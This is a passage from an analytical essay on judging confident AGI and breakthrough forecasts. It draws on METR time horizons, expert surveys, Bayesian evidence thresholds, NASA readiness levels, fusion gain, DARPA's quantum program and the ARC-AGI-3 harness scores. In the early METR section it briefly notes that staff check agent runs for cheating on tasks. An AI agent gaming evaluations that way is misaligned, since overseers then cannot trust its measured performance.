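A known route may also lead only part of the way to a goal. Evans suspected this had happened with self-driving cars. Machine learning had given engineers a clear way to build cars that drove fairly well, but he thought the last 10% might take most of the effort and need a different approach. By 2025 Waymo was selling more than 200,000 driverless rides a week, so the route went further than he feared. But Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared for, and a car that can drive anywhere a person can is further off.

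A trend that fails one of the tests may still lead to the goal. But a forecaster who relies on it is counting on someone to solve a problem nobody has solved yet, and should estimate the probability of that separately.

### How METR measures a time horizon

People who expect AGI soon often cite a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure it plots, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

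METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has three main steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and relies on expert estimates or test runs for the rest.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check the runs for cheating.
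3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

We can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

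Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because the main weakness of such systems is unreliability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. These two figures imply a β of about 1. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the model's 95% horizon would be only about 50 minutes and its 99% horizon only about 10 minutes.

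Nobody has measured those last two values. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so.

### How fast is the horizon growing?

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half to five months.

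The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

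The uncertainty is smaller for older models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new values were generally within the old margins of error. This suggests that the growth up to that point did not result from METR's particular choice of tasks, at least among tasks of that kind.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a task set that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

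### From 16 hours to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The number of doublings from 16 hours to 167 is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

That would take about 14 months at one doubling every four months, or about 24 months at one every seven. Counting from May 2026, an AI system would complete half of such month-long tasks by July 2027 or May 2028.

This calculation depends on several premises:

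- The starting value is right. But 16 hours was the limit of what METR could measure reliably.
- The doubling time stays constant. METR fitted an exponential curve because it matched the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and because it had seen no sign of slowing. That is a good reason to describe the past that way, but it doesn't explain why the growth should continue.
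- Month-long tasks are the same kind of task, only longer. METR counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Few people are given a month of such work with complete instructions and an automatic check at the end.
- Succeeding half the time is enough. That may be true if checking the result is cheap, but not if a failure wastes a month or does damage.

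The starting point also depends on whose tasks we count. Naam compared METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' use of AI. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks implied horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

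Part of this gap exists because METR's testers come to each task with little background. They may take up to ten times as long as someone who already knows the project. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

| Starting value | Doublings needed to reach 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, as Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |
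| 16 hours, METR's tasks, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 4 hours, METR's tasks, 80% success | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |
| 16 minutes, OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |

The last row assumes that the horizon for real work doubles as fast as METR's. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, though, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

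OpenAI's figures also suggest that length isn't the main reason agents fail on real work. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon must have been around two hours or more. That is at least seven times their 80% horizon, compared with about four times for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. If many short tasks fail for reasons such as unclear goals, agents that can work for longer will still fail at them.

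### Does the horizon track AGI?

Even a correct extrapolation would give only the date when a model completes half of a set of month-long software tasks. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon on its measure doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. When METR's researchers judged agents' work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

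Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Hardly any of the tasks include a penalty for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involves working with or against other agents. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and biased. These are good reasons to distrust the horizon lengths in hours, but weaker reasons to distrust the growth rate. If the testers all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice its correct length, but the doubling time would stay the same.

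The growth rate would be misleading if AI were improving much faster on METR's tasks than on other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined this using tests in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though much of the data was less reliable. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AGI, as defined here, would need a long horizon in nearly all of them, so the slowest areas matter most. If the horizon for one ability is 1,000 times shorter than the horizon for software, it will reach software's current level in about 40 months if it doubles every four months, but never if it isn't growing.

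Research judgement may be one of the slow areas. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the November results, describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Researchers have to make similar judgements when choosing what to work on, so these tests are more relevant to OpenAI's March 2028 goal than another doubling on software tasks would be.

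Nobody can yet say how far away AGI is in the units of any trend. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of heat. A small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Hours of human work are easier to interpret than points on an index, but a system doesn't become AGI at any particular number of hours.

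OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This suggests measuring progress by the share of such work that a system does better than people, but nobody has measured that share. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people may look back at GPT-6 Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a benchmark of automating workflows with several steps. These tests are closer to OpenAI's definition than software tasks are, but a system could score 100% on both and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

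### Why might the trend continue?

One reason to expect further progress is that companies keep spending more on computing and have found a productive way to use it. That method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its developers reward it for right answers. It works best when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI looked for recent acceleration in several measures of AI and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

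Part of this growth may be temporary. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold each year. After two years, it will be using as much computation for reinforcement learning as it originally used for all its training. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training computation, unless somebody finds a more efficient method.

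Feedback is a stronger reason for the trend to continue, because better models may help researchers build their successors sooner. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists modelled this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a summary that METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and a co-author say that the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is, and that they are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

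To see why the strength matters, suppose that the next doubling of the horizon takes four months, and that each doubling multiplies the time needed for the one after it by a factor f. (The model is a simplified illustration, not theirs.)

| f | 3.4 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, so each doubling takes longer | 15 months | 19 years |
| 1, a steady exponential | 14 months | 6.7 years |
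| 0.9, so each doubling takes less time | 12 months | 2.9 years |

Feedback hardly affects the date for month-long tasks, but it dominates any forecast that requires many more doublings. When f is 0.9, an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. Something would have to slow the process before then. Cunningham and his colleagues list possible limits, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But they describe their numerical estimates as a loose first draft.

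Another limit is how long each pass through the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that capability can't become infinite by a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Developers currently need weeks or months to train and test a large model. Growth could still be faster than exponential even if the time per pass doesn't rapidly approach zero.

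The best evidence that feedback is already at work comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's main estimate was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It looked for shortages of computing power, data and ideas, and found none likely to slow progress much within a year.

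Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the study's result unsurprising and extrapolates that fully self-driven improvement may be less than a year away. Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he calculates from the test scores a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

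Anthropic had METR redact most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't tell whether that reasoning answers these objections. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked. The estimate also applies to work that is easy to grade, so it is a good reason to expect METR's horizon to keep lengthening for another year, but a weaker reason to expect research judgement to keep improving over the same period.

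### Is anything still to be invented?

People who study AI disagree most about whether present methods lack something that AGI requires. For its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran a survey that asked about "scaling up current AI approaches" as a way to AGI. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models. Van der Weij reports 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

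The report accompanying the survey gave reasons for this doubt. According to The Decoder, the report found current systems lacking in several abilities, including long-term planning, learning continuously from experience, remembering particular events as people do, and understanding cause and effect.

The 76% figure is good evidence that many researchers expected AGI to need new ideas. But it doesn't show how many ideas they thought were missing or how long they expected the search to take, so it is poor evidence that AGI is far away. The meaning of "current approaches" has also shifted. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies had only begun to train models heavily on reasoning. A respondent who would have called today's long-running agents a new approach could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030.

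Those who think present methods are enough reply that gaps in ability have often closed without any single discovery. A model that can't learn continuously can still keep notes and read them later, and better training can improve how it uses them. Some of them expect results very soon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said METR's study of Anthropic made him think it much more likely that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, put the chance that companies would build it within the next year at about one in three.

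A forecaster who takes this view is extending a trend without knowing how each gap will close. The judgement tests are the most obvious reason to doubt this view.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong path altogether. One of his arguments is about errors. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model never gets back on course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

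P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 5,000.

The growth of METR's horizon is strong evidence against this argument. An agent working on a 16-hour task writes far more than 5,000 tokens and makes many mistakes. It often corrects them by running its code, reading the error message and trying again, so the assumption that it never recovers is false. The formula would still apply to mistakes that the agent can't detect.

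LeCun's other main argument, that text contains too little information about the physical world, is harder to dismiss. He holds that an intelligent machine needs a "world model" to predict the results of its actions, and that it would learn this model largely from video and other sensory data. METR's software tasks don't test this, because the agents do all their work on a computer. Even if LeCun is wrong about how far language models can go in software, he could still be right that they won't lead to AGI.

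Marcus agrees that larger language models alone won't be enough, but he attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. If he is right, the horizon has grown partly because engineers added components, and anyone extending the trend is assuming that engineers will find more.

### How much do expert dates help?

The wording of the question affected answers in a later survey of AI researchers about as strongly as it had in 2016. In October 2023 Grace's team asked 2,778 researchers for forecasts that assumed science would continue without major disruption. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. It gave an even chance of the full automation of all occupations only by 2116, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every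 job.

The dates also change quickly. A year earlier, the answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. No discovery in those twelve months obviously justified moving the second date by 48 years, so it would be a mistake to treat either set of dates as measuring how much work remains.

A date around 2047 is compatible with the AAAI result, because two decades is plenty of time to find a few missing ideas. Greenblatt and Shlegeris disagree with most of the researchers in both surveys, and they were reacting to evidence those researchers hadn't seen. But Rodriguez chose to quote them because the study changed their minds, so their numbers don't show how a typical expert would respond to it.

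### What would favour each side?

Another doubling on software tasks won't settle the dispute. People who think present methods are enough expect it, and so do many who think something is missing, so its likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1. The observations in this table would be more useful.

| View | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | Larger models trained in much the same way start to design evaluations that METR's staff find useful, and horizons for real work grow as fast as METR's | Software horizons keep doubling for two years while judgement hardly improves |
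| A few ideas are missing | A weakness, such as being unable to learn continuously, persists through several generations of models and disappears soon after someone introduces a new technique | The same weakness shrinks steadily as companies add computing power, without any new technique |
| Language models are the wrong path | Horizons stop growing despite much more computing power, or a system built on different principles learns the same tasks from far less data | Language models become reliable at unfamiliar physical work as well as software |

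Some of this evidence could arrive soon. METR can repeat its judgement tests on each new model, and OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how its agents perform on real research tasks. If the next few models still can't design a useful evaluation when their time horizons on software tasks reach a month, it will be much harder to argue that judgement and software ability are improving together.

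To use such results fairly, both sides have to decide beforehand what counts as a new idea. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2029 from a language model, a code interpreter and a new kind of memory. LeCun could say the memory was the missing piece, Marcus could credit the interpreter, and an enthusiast could say the company had only scaled up what it was doing in 2026.

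## What evidence should a confident claim supply?

Agreeing in advance on what counts as a new idea makes a later result easier to interpret, but people still have to decide how strong the result must be. Many people rely on the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in 1979.

*Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) defends the slogan in Bayesian terms, where an extraordinary claim has a low prior and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. The ratio a claim needs is the odds we want to end with divided by the odds we start from. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so going from 1% to 90% takes a ratio of 9 × 99, or 891.

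| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90% | Highest tolerable chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 11% |
| 10% | 81 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 891 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 8,991 | 0.011% |

The last column assumes that the evidence would certainly appear if the claim were true. Evidence can also appear for bad reasons, such as a faulty instrument or a test that was too easy. If there is a 2% chance of this, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 50, and a claim that starts with a 1% probability can't rise above 34%.

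Deming (2016) objects in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". He argues that people have used the slogan to discredit research on anomalies, and even to cast doubt on well-supported mainstream hypotheses. In his view, a claim isn't extraordinary just because it is new or contradicts the consensus.

Translating the word into a low prior only partly answers him, because somebody still has to say how low the prior is and where it came from. A listener who gives OpenAI's March 2028 claim a 30% chance needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 to reach 90%, while one who gives it 1% needs a ratio of about 890. The two may argue about the quality of a test result when they disagree about the prior.

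Deming defines extraordinary evidence as an extraordinarily large number of observations, but more observations don't help if they share a fault. In 2011 physicists with the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had arrived in Italy about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. They had recorded about 16,000 neutrinos, too many for chance to explain the result. The main cause was a badly connected optical cable, which had affected every measurement in the same way. A confident claim therefore requires a search for such faults and a clear statement of what would count as success.

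### NASA's readiness levels

NASA engineers began grading the maturity of new technologies in the 1970s. The agency now uses nine technology readiness levels, and the US Defense Department and the European Union have adopted versions of them.

1. Scientists have observed and reported the basic principle.
2. Somebody has described a practical use for it.
3. Analysis and experiments have shown that the critical function works.
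4. Engineers have tested the basic components together in a laboratory.
5. They have tested the components in a relevant environment, such as a chamber that imitates the cold and vacuum of space.
6. A prototype has worked in a relevant environment.
7. A prototype has worked where people will use it, such as in orbit.
8. The finished system has passed its tests.
9. The finished system has worked on a real mission.

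A goal that needs a breakthrough usually can't get past level 2 on NASA's technology readiness scale, because level 3 requires somebody to have made the critical function work. NASA generally expects a project to bring every critical new technology to level 6 before its preliminary design review. Engineers must support the level they claim with test results, and an independent board reviews the project.

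A technology readiness level applies to a particular design in a particular environment. Under NASA's guidance, flight-proven hardware drops to about level 5 if engineers put it into a new design for a new environment. This rule is useful for judging claims about AI, where people often assume that success in one setting will carry over to another.

Readiness levels don't measure how hard the next step will be. John Mankins, who wrote NASA's standard definitions of the nine levels, later proposed a separate scale for that. The levels may also not reveal problems in combining mature parts. By April 2007, all ten new technologies for the James Webb Space Telescope had passed their maturity reviews, and NASA planned to launch it in 2013, but it didn't launch until December 2021.

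### Energy gain in fusion

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a fusion fuel must do to return more energy than people spend on heating it. The usual modern version of his criterion gives the conditions for the fuel to keep itself hot. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron escapes with four fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus stays behind and heats the fuel. That heating has to match or exceed the heat the fuel loses:

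(n² / 4) × R × E ≥ 3nT / τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is their temperature in units of energy, and E is the energy of the helium nucleus. R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and τ is the time the fuel would take to lose its heat. Rearranging gives a single target for density, temperature and time:

n × T × τ ≥ 12T² / (R × E)

The target is lowest at about 160 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature, a magnetic machine with 10²⁰ fuel nuclei per cubic metre would have to hold its heat for about two seconds. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) compresses its fuel so much that less than a billionth of a second is enough.

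Fusion physicists can state how far they are from Lawson's target in the same units as their measurements, which nobody can do for AGI. Newspaper reports usually give the energy gain instead, which is the energy released divided by the energy put in, but people have measured the input at different places. In a November 2013 experiment, NIF's fuel released nearly twice the energy that reached it, which news reports presented as a breakthrough. The lasers had delivered about 100 times as much energy as the fuel released.

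| NIF experiment | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Gain over laser energy | Gain over electricity drawn, about 300 megajoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 1.9 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.00006 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.005 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 0.03 |

"Ignition" is also ambiguous. According to the NIF team's analysis, the August 2021 experiment met Lawson's criterion. But the definition that the US National Academy of Sciences adopted in 1997 requires more fusion energy than laser energy, which NIF first achieved in December 2022. Both announcements were accurate under their own definitions.

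To break even on electricity, a laser power plant needs

gain × laser efficiency × efficiency of turning heat into electricity ≥ 1

If the lasers are 10% efficient and the plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, the gain has to be at least 25, about six times NIF's result of April 2025. With NIF's own lasers, which are less than 1% efficient, it would have to be about 370. Magnetic machines are further behind on this measure; their record gain is still the 0.67 that the Joint European Torus in England reached in 1997.

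NIF's own scientists make the measurements by counting neutrons with several kinds of detector, and they publish the results for other physicists to examine. They have repeated a gain above 1 several times, so a fluke is very unlikely. But even a very high gain wouldn't show whether a reactor's walls would survive years of neutron bombardment or whether anyone could afford the fuel targets. A power plant would also have to fire several times per second, while NIF fires about once a day at most.

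### DARPA's test for quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and could in principle solve some problems far faster than any ordinary machine. In mid-2024 DARPA, the US defence research agency, started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful one by 2033. DARPA counts a machine as useful if the value of its computing exceeds its cost. Companies have to pass through three stages:

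- **Stage A** takes about six months and pays up to $1 million. The company describes a machine that it could plausibly build.
- **Stage B** takes about a year and pays up to $15 million. The company presents its research plan, the risks, and the prototypes that would reduce them.
- **Stage C** takes about three years and pays up to $300 million. A government team tests components and prototypes to see whether the company can build the machine as designed and make it work as intended.

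DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) limits the agency's Stage C payments in any year to half of what the company spends on developing the machine, so investors have to risk their own money too. Outside specialists help the government team with its checking, and DARPA may bar their organisations from also competing for a Stage A award. DARPA advises a company that expects to succeed by 2036 to say what it will have achieved by 2033.

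On 7 October 2026 DARPA moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into Stage C, the final stage of its quantum benchmarking programme, where Microsoft and PsiQuantum already were. The programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, describes this stage as the move "from plans to proof" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*), so a team can reach it before proving that its plans work. Microsoft reached it with a type of qubit that some physicists doubt it has made. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*, so the main results are still some years away.

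Companies can also describe DARPA's test as easier than it is. IBM (2026) announced that independent experts would determine whether a company can build a fault-tolerant quantum computer, meaning one that keeps working despite errors in its parts. DARPA's test also requires the computer's answers to be worth more than the computer costs.

DARPA estimates that at least one company is more likely than not to succeed by 2033, because the obstacles differ between technologies and between companies. This argument is sound if the companies' chances are independent. Six independent companies would each need only an 11% chance of success to make the chance that at least one succeeds 50%.

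But the six companies share at least one obstacle. In its call for proposals, DARPA says that in most cases nobody has completed a rigorous comparison between quantum computers and the best ordinary ones on real problems. If ordinary computers can do the valuable work more cheaply, all six companies will fail. A 30% chance of that would lower the chance that at least one company succeeds from 50% to 35%, unless each company's chance of building its machine is higher than 11%.

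The programme has other limits. Each company proposes its own method for putting a dollar value on its machine's computing, so a generous method could make a poor machine look useful. DARPA cannot test an approach that nobody submits, and even if every company fails, a useful quantum computer may still be possible. The public may also see only part of the evidence, because DARPA shares its findings with other parts of the US government and protects the companies' secrets, while the companies are largely free to choose which data they publish.

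### One AI model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the same model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions. The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

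OpenAI had argued for such settings before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Under the official harness, the model had to work out the game again after every move. OpenAI's products use both settings, so the company considered the higher score a better guide to real use.

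OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. It compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in a table, noting in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admitted that it had published the same comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

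ARC Prize concluded that both scores are valid but measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not claim that it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the results.

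ARC Prize also reported that it had wrongly expected AI systems to need more moves than people even when the systems solved a game. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The comparison with people also depends on how the games are scored. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public set, where players score higher by using fewer moves.

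Anyone who cites a score should state the harness, the settings and the set of tasks, and compare models only under the same conditions. A company choosing a model for its own products might reasonably care more about the 99.9%.

### What has OpenAI shown about March 2028?

OpenAI's claim about an automated AI researcher lacks a testable definition, which is the first thing all these standards require. OpenAI describes a system that can work under human supervision "to further progress on deep learning and alignment". The Information described the original target as systems that can do more advanced research than an intern. Neither description includes a set of tasks, a success rate or a limit on human help. In March 2028, OpenAI and a critic could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether OpenAI had succeeded.

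The intern is defined more clearly, because its well-defined research tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's figure for human help covers only tasks of four to eight hours, and over half of the successful ones needed some. If agents succeed on half of such tasks (an invented figure), they finish fewer than a quarter of them without help. That fits an intern, who is expected to need help, but it is little evidence for a system that needs only supervision.

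OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. A method like this will mostly miss the ability to choose a research direction, which separates a researcher from an intern, because people can rarely check the results of that choice within a few months.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday compares two kinds of effort and leaves out what the effort produced, so it is only a little like an energy gain. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point, that the number measures how much work the company gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

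On NASA's technology readiness scale, agents that write research code are at level 9 inside OpenAI, because researchers use them every day. The ability to choose worthwhile questions seems to be at level 3 at best, given how badly models did on METR's tests of judgement.

Outside researchers could directly test whether agents can do open-ended research. In a hypothetical case, they give agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors reject both of the agents' results.

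Suppose a capable automated researcher would satisfy such judges 60% of the time and a weaker system 10% of the time. The chance of two rejections would then be 16% for the capable one and 81% for the weaker one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. The rejections would count against a claim that the tested models could already do open-ended research, but much less against the claim about March 2028, since later models may do better.

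OpenAI could make its claim testable now by giving its system a research area and a computing budget, and recording every time a person steps in. Outside researchers could then compare the results with those of human teams, without knowing which were which. OpenAI could also commit to milestones for early 2027 and early 2028, as DARPA asks of quantum companies. Someone who gives the claim a 25% chance today needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27 to reach 90%. Success on a test like this could come close to that ratio, while another announcement based on the company's own measurements could not.

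### When "if" becomes "when"

Writers can also avoid supplying evidence by beginning with "if this were possible" and soon writing as though they had said "when this happens". The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained about this in *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer might say that if machines could read thoughts, we would need new privacy laws, and a page later discuss what those laws should contain. By then the reader has forgotten that nobody has shown such a machine to be possible. Nordmann also objected that this wastes ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on imagined problems instead of present ones.

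If there is a 5% chance that somebody builds a machine and an 80% chance that it would then threaten privacy, the chance of that threat is 4%. A writer who leaves out the chance that the machine is built may lead readers to think the threat is 80% likely.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that speculation isn't the real problem. She argued that if ethicists discussed only technologies likely to arrive, scientists would have no guidance about which ones to pursue, and some important ethical projects would become impossible. She thought ethicists should work on whatever would protect or create the most value, and that an unlikely development can sometimes matter more than a likely one.

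Both of them can be right. Roache gives good reasons to think about an unlikely machine, but those reasons don't make the machine more likely. For example, The Vanguard USA reports that attackers could store encrypted data today and decrypt it if a powerful enough quantum computer ever exists. Governments therefore have reason to change their encryption early, and they can do so without claiming that such a computer will be built.

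### What would justify "never"?

The claim that a breakthrough will never happen is also confident, and needs comparable evidence. Someone who starts with even odds that a goal is reachable can become 99% sure that it isn't only with evidence that is 99 times as likely if the goal is unreachable as if it is reachable. Three kinds of evidence can be that strong.

An impossibility proof can support a confident claim that a breakthrough won't come if its premises cover every way of reaching the goal. So can a failed search that would almost certainly have succeeded by now if the goal were reachable.

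A ratio of 99 requires a power of about 99%. A search with a power of 50%, which might have taken decades, gives a ratio of only 2, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 67%.

The third is a measured limit that the goal requires people to exceed and that they have good reason to think they can't. The Bell Rocket Belt's fuel consumption was such a limit for long flights with that design, but the limit has to apply to the goal itself, not just to one machine.

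The mathematician Gil Kalai has given this kind of reason for doubting quantum computers. He makes the testable claim that nobody can reduce their noise enough for error correction to work on a large scale. In December 2024 Google's researchers reported that errors in a stored, error-corrected qubit fell by about half each time they enlarged the group of physical qubits protecting it. That is strong evidence against Kalai's view, though he has urged caution about Google's data. Using a simpler error-correcting code, the same researchers found rare bursts of errors about once an hour. These bursts would be a measured limit if they were unavoidable, but nobody has yet shown that they are.

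Denying that a breakthrough will come by a given date needs much less support. Someone who gives the March 2028 claim a 10% chance is already 90% sure that OpenAI will miss its target. To become 99% sure, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 against the claim. Two rejections like those in the invented case would supply about half of that, but only if the models tested were those of early 2028.

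People who believe that no machine will ever do AI research on its own don't yet have any of the three kinds of evidence. The published proofs depend on premises that engineers may be able to avoid, and until recently researchers had too little computing power for their search to be a strong test. Researchers could still measure a limit, for example if research judgement stopped improving in every kind of AI system despite large increases in computing power, and somebody could explain why.

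## How should one decide when the odds cannot be trusted?

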